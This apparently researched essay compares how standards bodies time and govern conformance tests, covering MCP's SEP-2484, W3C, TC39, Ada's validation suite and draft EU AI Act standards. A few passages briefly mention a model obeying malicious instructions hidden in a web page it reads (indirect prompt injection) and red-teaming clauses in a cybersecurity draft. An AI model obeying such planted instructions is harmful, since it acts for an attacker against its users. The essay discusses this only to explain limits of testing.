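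*SDKs Tiering System* (SEP-1730; Harper and Weinberger, 2025) sorts SDKs into tiers to help users choose between them. An SDK in Tier 1 must pass every conformance test, one in Tier 2 must pass 80%, and Tier 3 has no minimum. The tiers also have maintenance requirements, such as fixing critical bugs within seven days in Tier 1. An SDK can lose Tier 1 status if tests fail continuously for four weeks. The 80% threshold does not distinguish between tests, so a Tier 2 SDK could be failing a trivial check or a serious one.

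A percentage of tests passed is informative only if the tests keep up with the specification. Otherwise, an SDK could score 100% while lacking a major new feature that no one had written a test for. SEP-2484 addresses this by requiring tests at the last step of a proposal. A proposal is Accepted once the Core Maintainers, who have the final say on the specification, agree that the feature belongs in it. To become Final, a proposal that changes observable behaviour also needs a test scenario merged into the shared conformance repository, and its reference implementation must pass that scenario.

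The scenario comes with a traceability file, which has a row for each MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT in the proposal's specification. Each row identifies either the check for that requirement or the reason for leaving it out. Failing a check for a SHOULD produces only a warning, and a MAY needs no row. There are two acceptable reasons for an exclusion:

- The testing framework can't yet express the check, in which case the row should link to an open issue about it.
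- The requirement concerns something that no one can observe in the protocol, such as how an application displays a result to its user.

With the file, people can check whether every requirement has a row instead of arguing about how many tests are enough. The file also makes weak coverage visible. If a proposal has ten MUSTs and eight exclusions, either the proposal is hard to test or the test writer stopped early. But a complete file doesn't guarantee good tests, because a row with one easy check looks much like a row with twenty demanding ones.

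The Model Context Protocol requires tests before a proposal can become Final, for nearly the same reason that Ficarra gave. If the rule applied at Accepted, people would have to write tests for features that the Core Maintainers might reject. The maintainers still encourage authors to draft a scenario before that decision, especially for complex proposals, because writing one forces them to be precise about each MUST and reveals cases they glossed over in the prose. They don't require this early draft, since a small proposal may not justify the effort.

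SEP-2484 explains why a reference implementation, which was already required, is not enough. The implementation proves that the feature can be built and shows one valid interpretation of the text. Suppose the text requires a server to refuse an expired login, and the reference implementation, written in TypeScript, refuses by closing the connection. A programmer writing an SDK in Rust can't tell from this code whether closing the connection is required or was only the first programmer's choice. A test has to accept everything the text allows and nothing else, so whoever writes it has to find out which, and if the text is unclear, the specification needs fixing. Similarly, an AI developer could show that one assistant keeps customers' data private without clarifying what the standard requires of other assistants.

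The proposal's sponsor, who guides it through review, is responsible for the tests. The sponsor must make sure that someone, often the proposal's author, writes the scenario. The sponsor also decides which sentences count as requirements and checks that the file is complete, but leaves the test code to the conformance repository's reviewers. The maintainers considered letting the people who run that repository judge whether the tests were sufficient. They decided against it because it would have given a veto to a group that no one had elected to approve specification changes.

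SEP-2484 also protects SDK maintainers from changes to the test suite. Each tier assessment is pinned to one release of the suite, and tests added later count only when a subsequent assessment adopts a newer release. Without pinning, an SDK that passed all 50 checks would drop to 50 of 55, or 91%, if someone added five checks that it failed. It would no longer qualify for Tier 1, although its code had not changed. The drawback is that a newly discovered fault doesn't affect any SDK's tier until an assessment adopts a release that tests for it. This delay is tolerable for a message format, but under a safety standard a model could keep its pass for months after someone publishes a way to break it.

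All these tests cover messages between programs, not the safety of a model's behaviour. A test can check that a server returns the right error code when a program asks for a missing file, but not whether a model will obey a malicious instruction hidden in a web page it reads through the protocol. Some safety measures that the protocol could require might also go untested. If a proposal required applications to show a confirmation box before running a tool, the sponsor could exclude that requirement from testing because it concerns only what appears on the user's screen. Proposals with no observable requirements are exempt from the gate. Datla and colleagues found no rule in Articles 8–15 of the EU AI Act that an outsider could test by inputs and outputs alone, so a text like that could pass a gate of this kind without any tests.

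### How the gates compare

| | W3C | TC39 | Model Context Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is frozen when people write the tests | No fixed point, though the advice is to wait for a fairly stable text | The whole design, except for what testing, implementation or usage reveals | The decision to include the feature, while the wording can still change |
| Who writes them | Mostly the working group, with outside contributors | The champion or someone working with the champion | Often the proposal's author, with the sponsor responsible |
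| Who judges them sufficient | W3C's staff, as part of implementation experience | The committee | The sponsor, using the traceability file |
| If test and text disagree | The group works out which is wrong | No stated order of priority | The text prevails |
| Sense of "tests first" | Before the text is final | Before the text is final and before browsers are asked to implement it | Before the text is final and before most SDKs add the feature |

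None of the three bodies requires tests before the text is drafted, although W3C describes that approach and some of its groups have tried it. All three leave room for a few early tests. It therefore seems sensible for a committee to write a few tests while it is still debating the design, to check whether its wording has a definite meaning, and to commission the full suite only after it has committed to the design. TC39's version of that commitment seems best suited to an AI safety standard, because it stops committee members from reopening old arguments but still lets them correct the text when a test shows that two competent people read it differently.

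W3C's rule requiring two working implementations would transfer less well to AI safety. For a web feature, two products that agree are good evidence that the text is clear, and a feature that no one can build has no place in the standard. If a safety committee required two existing models to pass every test, it could meet that condition by setting its limits at whatever those models already achieve. But the committee might be right to require something that no current model does. Two implementations would still be useful for checking that a test is workable and that a capable system can pass it, but not for deciding how strict the requirement should be.

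A JavaScript champion writes the tests for a feature they want to advance. The other committee members have good reason to look for gaps in those tests, because browser makers all suffer when web pages behave differently in different browsers. AI developers on a safety committee would also compete with one another, but they might all prefer a test that is easy to pass. If a safety committee adopted TC39's gate, it would be wise to have someone other than the developers judge whether the tests are sufficient.

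### When the test and the text disagree

Eventually a product will fail a test and its maker will claim that the test is wrong. According to W3C's 2006 article, when implementations of a feature differ, the specification may be ambiguous, the test may be wrong, or one or more products may be incorrect. The working group analyses the results until it finds a solution. W3C's older guidelines recommend keeping the tests at W3C partly because challenges to both the tests and the specification increase once people start using a suite, and the working group is the best place to deal with them first.

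SEP-2484 makes the specification authoritative and treats any test that contradicts it as a bug. An implementer who objects to a test opens an issue that cites the relevant text. Once a conformance maintainer labels the test as disputed, it stops counting towards anyone's tier until the dispute is over. Most disputes should end with a corrected test, a clearer specification or an explanation of why the test stands. If the two sides can't agree on what the specification means, either can ask the Core Maintainers for a ruling.

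The Low Entropy blog post *standard principles* asks what a specification is still good for if the tests are thorough enough that a programmer should be able to build a compatible product from them alone. One answer is that tests cover only the inputs their authors thought of. If the tests overrode the specification, a product that behaved correctly on those inputs and badly on all others would conform by definition. Another is that the Core Maintainers approve the specification, while other people review the test code. If tests could override the specification, those reviewers could change the protocol by merging a test.

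Both reasons apply even more strongly to AI, where the possible inputs are endless and a suite's verdicts may depend on a model judge that makes mistakes. If the judge fails an assistant for a harmless answer, the developer should be able to point to the standard's text and have the verdict overturned. This works only if the text is specific enough to settle the dispute. If the standard requires "adequate" protection, the developer can't use the text to show that the test is wrong, and whoever hears the appeal will be deciding what the requirement is.

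## What early and late test writing led to

The Ada programming language provides the fullest record of what happens when people start a conformance suite before the standard is finished. The US Department of Defense wanted one language for its critical systems, including the computers built into weapons. According to Ada Home, a website for Ada programmers, the preliminary design was named Ada in June 1979, work on the suite began that September, and the final design was due in July 1980. The suite, called the Ada Compiler Validation Capability, tested compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions a machine can run.

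The Department hired the software company SofTech to write it. In *The Ada Compiler Validation Capability*, SofTech's John Goodenough (1981) described the work as a strategy for enforcing conformance "when it really counts—before widespread implementation".

### SofTech's plan

SofTech's *Ada Compiler Validation Capability* (1979), a long-range plan submitted on 26 November, explains why the timing mattered. If the suite was poor, compilers with significant errors could win official approval. Correcting the errors after customers had started using the compilers would often be expensive, so each faulty compiler would in effect create its own dialect of Ada.

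SofTech's main task for the first ten months was to write an Implementers' Guide. The guide would go through the language manual one subsection at a time and spell out what each implied for a compiler, such as which programs it must reject and what a test should check. One sample analysis dealt with empty slices of an array (a numbered list of values). The manual didn't require the bounds of an empty slice to lie within the array, so a compiler that reported an error when they fell outside it would be wrong. A programmer could easily miss this because the manual never stated it directly. Dialects often began with an honest misreading, so SofTech expected the guide to prevent such faults as well as help its own test writers.

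The language designers were due to deliver a revised draft on 1 March 1980 and a final specification on 15 May. SofTech therefore planned three drafts of the guide. The January draft would cover only the most stable parts of Ada, an intermediate draft would follow in March, and the May draft would cover the whole revised language. Selected outsiders would read the drafts and comment at design reviews, so SofTech could learn from people already building experimental compilers.

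SofTech also planned a class of tests for parts of the manual that were ambiguous. For example, a programmer could tell the compiler to store a number between 0 and 15 in four bits, but the manual was unclear about whether the bits 1000 then meant eight or zero. A test could report which meaning a compiler used, without passing or failing it. SofTech would use the results to inform users and improve the manual. An AI safety committee could do the same with a disputed word like "disclose" by running a draft test on several assistants and recording how each behaves before deciding what to require.

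The first version of the suite would cover tasking (running several activities at once), input and output, and the correctness of optimised code only at a basic level. SofTech said this was because Ada left compiler writers a lot of freedom in these areas, which increased the number of tests needed.

The main risk SofTech identified was that the designers would fall behind schedule. The next was that the manual would be very hard to interpret, in which case the test writers would have to ask the designers many questions and wait for answers. SofTech had already seen signs of this in what it called the "seemingly simpler areas" of the language.

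### Errors in the tests

The language took much longer to settle than the plan assumed. *Ada compiler validation* (Goodenough, 1987) lists three editions of the manual, dated 1980, July 1982 and 1983. The guide it cites is from October 1980, three months after SofTech had meant to deliver the final version. AdaCore's *Timeline of Ada* puts the publication of the suite, the approved American standard and the first validated implementation in 1983. In April of that year, *Validation of first Ada compiler* (peterr, 1983) relayed the news that New York University's Ada/Ed had passed version 1.1 of the suite.

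Even so, the early start achieved its main aim. The suite was ready when the first implementation was, so the Department could require a pass from the beginning. In *Assessment of the Ada Validation Process*, Hook and Lehman (1985) counted 45 validations completed by the end of 1985, 27 of them that year.

Compiler vendors also disputed 117 tests in about a year, while versions 1.5 and 1.6 were in use. A panel of language experts settled each dispute, in 14 days on average. The organisers withdrew 65 of the disputed tests, which Hook and Lehman put at about 3% of the suite. Of the tests withdrawn from version 1.6, 25 had already been withdrawn from version 1.5, so someone had put tests known to be faulty back without correcting them.

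The 3% error rate was a real problem for vendors, even though it seems low for more than 2,000 programs based on a difficult manual. A vendor that validated early in the year could pass a test that the organisers withdrew a few months later. If the vendor had built its compiler to satisfy that test, it might have to change the compiler, and no one had published a schedule for the corrected tests. Writing tests early does not by itself prevent this. The organisers also need to announce which tests are in doubt and when the replacements will arrive.

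Each version had a six-month public review before release, yet the organisers usually removed faulty tests in the first three months after release. Vendors filed most disputes after setting a date for their official tests. A participant in the 1996 Usenet discussion *ACVC tests* wrote that even vendors generally didn't look at tests before the formal release, and could not recall any technical comments from users. People seem to check a test carefully only when their own product may fail it. A draft AI suite would probably get better criticism if developers had to run it and publish their results than if a committee invited comments.

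Some faults in the tests appeared only when someone tried them on a new kind of product. A team at Florida State University built an Ada compiler for a small embedded computer with no external storage, so programs on it could not create or open files. The team found errors in many of the input and output tests, apparently because no one had ever run them on such a machine. Only about 30 of the 250 tests did anything significant there. The test writers had worked from the manual and had not thought of a computer without files, although Ada was meant partly for small embedded machines.

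The tests seem to have improved. Reports from the Ada Validation Facility, which ran official tests, show that 16 of the 2,279 tests in version 1.7 had been withdrawn by June 1986, and 19 of the 2,399 in version 1.8 by that December. Both shares are below 1%, though the organisers could have withdrawn more tests from either version later.

### Coverage and the missing tests

*The DoD Ada validation suite (interesting paper)*, a Usenet post (Jacky, 1988), quotes Goodenough's assessment from 1986. The suite then had 2,400 programs, and its developers had identified about 1,400 more that they needed "just to cover all aspects of the language adequately". Almost seven years after work began, the suite had about 63% of the tests its developers thought it needed for adequate coverage.

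Two years later, a new version covered about three-quarters of the test objectives, according to a news report quoted by Dale Worley (1988), a user who had found a bug in a validated compiler. He noted that tests for chapter 13 of the manual were only just being added. The features in that chapter let a programmer control how the compiler lays out data in memory, which matters a great deal when a program communicates with a radio or a missile. Those tests came five years after the standard, and until then a buyer could choose a validated compiler for an embedded system without knowing how well it handled one of the features the system most depended on.

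Although the project started testing early, it still had a late-testing problem. SofTech sensibly began with the parts that were stable and easy to specify, but the parts it put off included some that mattered most to the buyers. A committee on AI safety could easily do the same. Tests for forbidden phrases and planted order numbers would be ready first, and tests for an agent that does harm over several days might arrive years later, or never. The committee would then need to state very clearly which requirements had no tests, or people would assume that a pass covered them all.

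### What a certificate told buyers

A compiler passed if it gave acceptable results on every test that applied to it. In the December 1986 validation, the testers ran 2,138 of the 2,399 tests. They left out the 19 withdrawn tests and 242 others that needed more numerical precision than the compiler supported. This was legitimate because the standard allowed compilers to differ in precision, but a buyer who saw only the word "validated" would not have known that tests had been left out.

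SofTech had said from the start that the suite was not a complete acceptance test. It did not measure how fast a compiler ran, how efficient its output was, or how helpful its error messages were. Ada/Ed, for example, passed although it was far too slow for practical work.

A certificate also did not always mean that anyone had tested that particular compiler. *Program Office Guide to Ada* (Ausnit, Ansarov and Cohen of SofTech, 1986) explained a proposed policy to Air Force managers. Because testing every compiler on every machine took too long, the policy would let a vendor test a base compiler, adapt it for a related machine, and register the new version as validated on the vendor's own word. Ausnit and colleagues warned that the vendor had a vested interest and that no objective standard existed for deciding whether the new version conformed. They advised managers to place the most confidence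 in a compiler that had itself passed a recent version of the suite on the same configuration, and to do their own acceptance testing as well.

AI developers change their models far more often than vendors changed compilers in the 1980s, so they would have an even stronger reason to ask that a pass for one version also cover later versions. One pass might then cover dozens of later versions of an assistant that no one had tested.

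Buyers and vendors were still arguing about the value of validation ten years later, as in *Ada Core Technologies and Ada95 Standards* (McCabe and Dewar, 1996). John McCabe wrote control software for satellite instruments, where a failure could cost $250 million. He wanted "validated" to mean that a compiler handled the whole language correctly, and he was disturbed by the number of basic faults in the validated compiler he used. Robert Dewar, whose company developed the Ada compiler GNAT, replied that no test suite could guarantee this. He thought validation showed that the vendor had left no significant gaps, had implemented the tested parts accurately, and understood the language thoroughly.

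Dewar had an interest in defending validation, but he didn't exaggerate its value. He said that if he had to choose, he would trust the experience of GNAT's thousands of users over the suite, though validation had exposed some faults all those users had missed. The two kinds of evidence complement each other because users mostly try ordinary things, while a test writer working through the manual also tries rare ones.

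No one seems to have measured how much the suite improved compilers. Garlington (1996), in *ACVC and Compiler Quality*, searched the official documents for evidence that the suite had met its stated goal of making programs easier to move between compilers, and found none. Goodenough replied with references to his two papers, but the exchange produced no measurement. Ada shows that starting a large suite early is feasible and that the tests catch real faults, but no comparable language had a late suite, so we can't tell how much the early start contributed.

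### Ada 95 and CSS 2.1

The next version of Ada comes closest to such a comparison. According to Ada Home's *Ada Compiler Validation Capability (ACVC)* (1996), the new standard was approved in January 1995, and version 2.1 of the suite became compulsory in March 1997. In the 26 months between, vendors could use either version 1.11, the old suite, or version 2.0, an early edition of the new one. Certificates earned with either would last until March 1998.

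Ada 95 had tests during this time. One Ada 95 compiler had completed testing with version 2.0 of the test suite by 17 October 1995, only nine months after Ada 95 was approved, according to a report to the Ada Joint Program Office, which ran the programme for the Department. Dewar said that version 2.0 had tests for every part of the language but did not cover all the new parts thoroughly. Version 2.1 was to add 376 more tests.

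One consequence was confusion about what "validated" meant. McCabe had heard from a vendor's employee that version 2.0 tested only what the old and new languages had in common. Dewar said this was false and guessed that the employee was thinking of transitional validations, in which a compiler didn't have to pass the tests for new features. Two compilers could therefore both have a current certificate when only one had passed any tests of Ada 95's new features. Buyers had to read the full validation reports to find out which one had.

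Dewar expected the later suite to be more effective because its writers had learned from 12 years of experience. Many of the older tests checked one feature in isolation. For the new tests, the writer asked how a programmer would use the feature and then wrote a realistic program around it. Test writers in 1979 could hardly have done this well, because no one had yet written large programs in Ada.

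CSS 2.1, a version of the language that controls the appearance of web pages, is a clearer case of late tests. W3C made it a Candidate Recommendation in February 2004 but did not publish the final Recommendation until June 2011. Many of the tests arrived late in this period, including about 7,000 that Microsoft contributed while developing Internet Explorer 8, which it released in 2009. By then, browsers had supported most of the features for years. When browsers produced different results on a test, the working group had to decide whether to change the test, the specification, or behaviour that existing web pages might rely on. W3C returned the document to Working Draft in 2005 and again in December 2010. Correcting the many errors inherited from CSS 2 also contributed to the delay, but because the tests came late, the group was still settling details of the specification long after web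 designers had started to depend on it.

### Agreement among JavaScript engines

In 2018, the software company Bocoup set out to write tests for Test262, the JavaScript committee's test suite, covering every feature at Stage 3 of the committee's process, whether or not anyone had started to build it. Thompson (2019), in *Test262 Helps Advance JavaScript Proposals to Standardization*, reported on 11 April 2019 that this had produced 12,278 new tests, about a third of the 36,103 then in the suite.

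Bocoup also measured how closely JavaScript engines, the parts of browsers and other programs that run JavaScript, agreed. It ran the tests on several engines and added up the differences in their pass rates on each test. A score of 100% meant all the engines gave the same results. The average for all tests was 81%. For Stage 3 features it was 33%, but a few features with very many tests lowered that figure. When each feature counted equally, the average was 51%.

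These results don't show that early tests lead to poor agreement, or that established features agree well because of their tests. Stage 3 features were new, and only some engines had them. If one engine out of four has built a feature, it passes most of the tests and the others fail them, so agreement is low however good the tests are. If none of the four has built it, they all fail together, and a score based only on similarity is high. The established features had also had years of bug fixes and pressure from users. To isolate the effect of timing, Bocoup would have had to compare similar features with early and late tests at the same age, ideally after choosing at random which features got early tests.

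Thompson's examples are more useful than the scores. In January 2018, browser makers withdrew a feature for sharing memory between parts of a program because of a security flaw in computer processors. The committee normally can't rename a function that has already shipped, because existing websites might stop working, but the withdrawal let it change the confusing name Atomics.wake to Atomics.notify at its May meeting. Bocoup added the new name to Test262, and the resulting failures prompted the developers of all four browser engines to make the change before they shipped the feature again.

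In another case, the committee extended the same feature to a new type of large integer. Bocoup had already written the tests, so engine developers could import them instead of writing their own. This saved every team work and gave them all the same interpretation of the text.

Thompson also reports that the early tests helped uncover design problems in the text, but doesn't say how many or how serious they were. Bocoup had been writing the tests, so it had a reason to present the results favourably. There doesn't seem to be any published comparison of how many proposals changed late before and after TC39 adopted Stage 2.7, in which test writing follows agreement on the design.

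### Experiments on test-first programming

Researchers have run controlled experiments on a smaller version of the question. In test-driven development, a programmer writes a short test for something the program can't yet do, writes just enough code to pass it, tidies the code, and repeats. Supporters believe this produces better software than testing the code after writing it.

Erdogmus, Morisio and Torchiano (2005), in *On the Effectiveness of the Test-First Approach to Programming*, divided 24 undergraduates into two groups that built the same program one feature at a time. One group wrote the tests for each feature before the code, and the other wrote them just after it. The test-first students wrote more tests on average, but their programs were not better on average. Students who wrote more tests tended to be more productive, and in both groups the minimum quality of the programs increased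 with the number of tests.

In *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process*, Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues (2017) further separated the ingredients of test-driven development. They analysed 82 recordings of 39 professional programmers' work on set tasks. For each recording, they measured how often the programmer wrote the test first, how short the work cycles were, how much the cycles varied in length, and how much effort went into tidying the code. They used regression models to relate these measures to how correctly the program worked and how much the programmer got done.

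Short, even cycles went with better results on both counts, while whether programmers wrote the test or the code first made no important difference. Fucci and colleagues concluded that the benefits people claim for test-driven development may come from its small, steady steps. The programmers were not randomly assigned to long or short cycles, so more skilled programmers may have worked in shorter ones. Still, if writing the test first were a large advantage in itself, these results would probably show some sign of it.

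These findings apply only in part to standards committees, because a delay that makes no difference to one programmer could create much more work for a committee. A programmer who writes the test second usually does so within the hour and can correct the code immediately. A committee may write its tests two years after the standard, when companies have built products and the members have moved on to other work. Changing a sentence in the standard then takes a new round of meetings and votes, and perhaps changes to a dozen products.

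Tests also serve a different purpose for a standards committee. The programmers had a fixed task, and the researchers measured whether their code did it. A committee is still deciding what the standard should require, and an early test helps largely by showing when two people understand a sentence differently. An experiment on programmers working alone can't detect that benefit.

The finding about small steps may apply better to AI safety standards. SofTech worked in a similar way, though more slowly, over its three iterations, analysing one part of the language and collecting comments before moving on to the next. A safety committee could take a single requirement, write five or ten test conversations for it, try them on a few models, and correct the wording before starting another. That seems a better lesson to draw from the experiments than a strict rule about which document comes first.

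### When to write early and when to wait

The best reason to write tests early is still that a draft is easy to change. Even renaming Atomics.wake became possible only after every browser had withdrawn the feature. The evidence that early tests find many faults in a text is weaker. SofTech and Bocoup both report finding problems, but neither published a count, so the size of the benefit is a matter of judgement.

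The rework that early tests require is easier to see. Ada's manual went through two more editions after 1980, and the test writers had to revise their tests to match. This is probably tolerable if test writers begin with the parts least likely to change, as SofTech did, and write few tests for the rest.

Early tests can also lock in a design too soon. A vendor that has built a product to pass a test has a reason to oppose any change to that test, even one that corrects a mistake. For AI safety, this danger is greatest with lists of attacks and numerical limits. Attack scenarios written for chatbots that only answer questions would miss most of what can go wrong when an agent reads email and runs programs. Developers might still defend the old tests because they already know how to pass them.

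The neglect of what is hard to test may be the most serious consequence, because it is easy to overlook when a large number of tests suggests a thoroughness that may not exist. Ada's suite grew to more than 2,000 tests while an important chapter had almost none. Writing tests late doesn't prevent this, since a group that writes them after publication may also start with the easy ones and stop when the money runs out.

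Writing tests early makes most sense when the committee has agreed on what it wants, the right answer is clear, and mistakes will be hard to correct once people build to the standard. The rule against showing one customer another's order number meets these conditions, as do rules about what an agent must record in its log. Waiting makes more sense when no one yet knows how people will use or attack the system, because the tests would mostly reflect their writers' guesses. Ada's test writers needed years of experience with real programs before they could write realistic tests, and a committee on AI agents may need similar experience.

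A single standard will usually contain both settled and unsettled requirements, so a committee doesn't have to choose one date for the whole suite. It could publish tests for the settled requirements with the first draft, then set a date for each of the other tests and name a person responsible for it. SEP-2484 already requires anyone who writes a change to the Model Context Protocol to account for every requirement they leave untested. Adding a deadline would address the problem Ada's buyers had, when the tests for chapter 13 were always due in some later version.

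## What AI safety standards give a tester to check

Whether a committee can publish tests alongside its first draft depends largely on what the draft requires. AI standards contain four kinds of requirement, covering an organisation's processes, its documents and records, how it tests its systems, and how those systems behave. Conformance suites work best for requirements on behaviour because they test a product's outputs. The European standards now in preparation consist mostly of the other three kinds.

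### Four kinds of requirement

Two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards for the EU's AI Act through a joint committee, JTC 21. Their first major standard covers quality management and includes examples of three of the four kinds. It applies to providers, the companies and other bodies that put an AI system on the market under their own name.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft of this standard released for comment, includes the sentence "The provider shall plan the monitoring and re-evaluation of suppliers." This is a process requirement for an auditor to check by asking to see the plan, talking to the people who carry it out and looking at the files on a few suppliers.

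A requirement on documents comes a few clauses earlier: "For each AI system, the provider shall establish and maintain technical documentation." The provider must also be able to identify each version of the system and link it to its documents, so a script could compare the version number a system reports with the number on the file. But a script can't decide whether the documentation contains the required "comprehensive, detailed, technical and specific information".

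Records that the system itself produces are easier to test. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* suggests that standards define the fields of a log, such as the input, the output, the model version and any calls to outside tools. A tester could then send a system 20 known requests and check that the log held 20 entries with the right contents. That test would be about as definite as the one for the malformed message.

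The third kind of requirement concerns test procedures. Under the quality management draft, the provider must document test plans that include "methods and numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. It must also describe the test conditions so that others can reproduce them. The provider chooses the limits, so if one company allows its recruitment tool to wrongly reject 2% of qualified applicants and another allows 10%, both could meet this requirement. An assessor who checked only for a plan, a limit and a result within that limit would pass both.

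Under the same draft, the provider must write requirements for each of its AI systems that are complete, unambiguous and "able to be verified or validated". The provider therefore has to write the kind of testable specification that an outsider would like to find in the standard. If it published that specification with its test plan, anyone with access to the system could check its claims against them. The draft describes the technical documentation as evidence for auditors, public authorities and notified bodies (the organisations that EU countries designate to carry out third-party assessments), but does not list customers or researchers.

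Article 15 of the AI Act is an example of the fourth kind, a requirement on behaviour. It requires high-risk systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. A tester can measure how often a system is right, but the Act gives no number to compare the result with.

Checking behaviour can find faults that checks on the other kinds of requirement miss. In *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation*, Forster, Autischer and colleagues (2026) discuss earlier assessments that used a catalogue from Germany's Fraunhofer institutes, and say that technical tests during an audit could reveal uncertain results and poor performance for particular groups of people, which a review of documents alone might miss. They mention this only in passing and give no figures, but it is plausible because a provider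 can document only the faults it knows about.

### How far the European standards have got

The AI Act sets what EU law calls essential requirements, which define the result a product must achieve or the hazard it must deal with but leave the technical solution open. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC to cover areas including risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

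Providers don't have to use these standards, but a provider that follows its own method must defend it point by point. One that follows a cited standard can rely on a method that others have already evaluated. The wording also matters because most providers of high-risk systems may assess their own compliance. If a standard leaves a decision open, the company that wants to sell the system will usually make that decision.

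Of the standards that matter most here, JTC 21 had finished only the one on quality management by August 2026. That standard completed formal approval on 11 June, and iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists its publication date as 4 August. The entry marks it "Not Harmonized", so following it did not yet give a presumption of conformity.

The draft risk management standard entered enquiry, the stage when national standards bodies comment and vote, in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm. It requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The draft's testing clause covers the test plan, tests under real-world conditions, monitoring and reporting. A tester working from it would still have to get the pass mark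 from the provider.

The cybersecurity draft gives a tester more to work with. It entered its enquiry on 7 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. The text of the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has separate clauses on red-teaming and on tests for poisoned training data, adversarial inputs and leaks of confidential information. One subclause covers how much the attacker knows, which the test writer for the privacy rule had to decide alone. The draft also defines indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the AI system later reads.

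But the cybersecurity draft allows a provider to use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if it justifies them in its documentation. This is sensible in a field that changes so quickly, though it means a suite can't fail a system merely for lacking a listed safeguard. The tests would have to measure whether attacks succeed. The subclause on acceptance criteria shares a page with two other subclauses on testing, which leaves little room for limits that vary with the type of system.

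Logging reached its enquiry on 28 May, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. Accuracy and robustness, which are furthest behind, originally shared one document, the second part of the AI trustworthiness framework series. The ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), an entry in the Serbian standards institute's catalogue, shows that this part had not yet reached its enquiry in January 2026. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, listed the second part as covering transparency instead, and its list of major European projects included no part on accuracy or robustness.

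Accuracy has since reappeared as a fourth part, covering terminology, requirements and guidance for all sectors, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 4 August 2026 as the start date of Germany's national project for it. The properties that are easiest for a tester to express as a number are therefore among those with the least finished text.

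CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up the work. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft can skip the formal vote if its enquiry goes well. The committee then deals with the enquiry comments in the next version, which it starts preparing immediately after publication. CEN and CENELEC call this an exceptional and temporary measure. The law firm CMS reports that they also set up a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts, and that several committee members warned that the changes could undermine consensus.

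The fast track is understandable when a law depends on standards that aren't finished, but it is a poor way to find untestable wording. Someone who tries to write a test during the enquiry can report that a clause has two meanings, but the committee may still publish the clause unchanged and correct it in the second edition, after providers have built their procedures around the first. TC39 introduced Stage 2.7 to avoid a similar problem.

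The delays have also changed the law's timetable. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, described the original transition periods as two years for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and three years for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The first of these obligations would have applied from August 2026. Pressure grew to postpone the obligations, and the Commission gave the missing standards as a main reason when it proposed a delay in November 2025. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. The obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

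### The dispute over thresholds

The drafters have reasons for leaving out numbers. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that "appropriate" accuracy depends on four choices, each involving a judgement about which errors matter. They illustrate the choices with software that looks for melanoma in photographs of moles.

The provider first has to choose a metric. Suppose 20 people in a group of 10,000 have melanoma. Software that always answers "no melanoma" would have an accuracy of 99.8%, but its recall, the share of real cancers it finds, would be zero. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, also matters, because a false alarm causes worry and an unnecessary appointment.

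The provider must then decide how to balance the metrics. A common way to combine precision P and recall R is the F1 score, which equals 2PR/(P + R). If tool A has 95% recall and 20% precision, and tool B has 70% recall and 60% precision, their F1 scores are 0.33 and 0.65. B scores much higher even though it misses 30 cancers in every 100, while A misses only five. A standard that required a minimum F1 score would be objective and easy to test, but it could still favour the tool that leads to more deaths.

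The third choice is which data to use for measuring the metrics. If the photographs include few people with dark skin, a good average could hide poor results for them. The provider can balance the data by sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis, but balancing every combination requires a very large dataset. When there are several photographs of each patient, keeping them all in either the training data or the test data gives a better idea of how the software will do with new patients, but makes other features of the photographs harder to balance.

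Finally, the provider sets the threshold. A tool that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients should perhaps be better than the dermatologist, but one that helps a general practitioner decide whom to refer might be useful with a lower score. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that, across all the Act's high-risk uses, "prescriptive metrics or uniform thresholds cannot work". They expect the harmonised standard to focus on procedure and leave the hardest choices to providers, and ultimately to the authorities that enforce the law.

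Robustness raises similar problems. A technical report on neural networks defines it as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no finite set of tests could establish. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking which aspect of performance must remain stable, and against what changes. It compares two studies of software that detects disease in medical images. The first, on kidney cancer, tested the software against six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. The second, on tuberculosis, trained the software on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Both measured how much worse the software became at separating sick patients from healthy ones, but a good result in one would not be evidence of a good result in the other.

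These examples show that one threshold for all high-risk AI would be a mistake, but they don't rule out a committee setting one for a particular task. Once a standard specifies that the software supports referrals by general practitioners, in a population with a known rate of melanoma, most of the variation that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe is gone. People would still disagree about how many missed cancers to accept, but regulators make such decisions about medicines and machinery, and somebody has to make one before the software can go on sale.

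The opposing case starts from the Commission's request, described by Tamponi and colleagues, for concrete, verifiable technical specifications, including procedures for verification, validation and testing. Under this request, a standard that can't cover every intended purpose should at least give providers a range of technical options and guidance on applying them. The criteria for assessing a harmonised standard also call for mandatory text that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. Tamponi and colleagues consider the current and planned robustness standards insufficient to meet the request. They also think the Joint Research Centre is asking for two things that are hardly compatible: a few requirements for all sectors, and requirements clear enough to guide particular uses.

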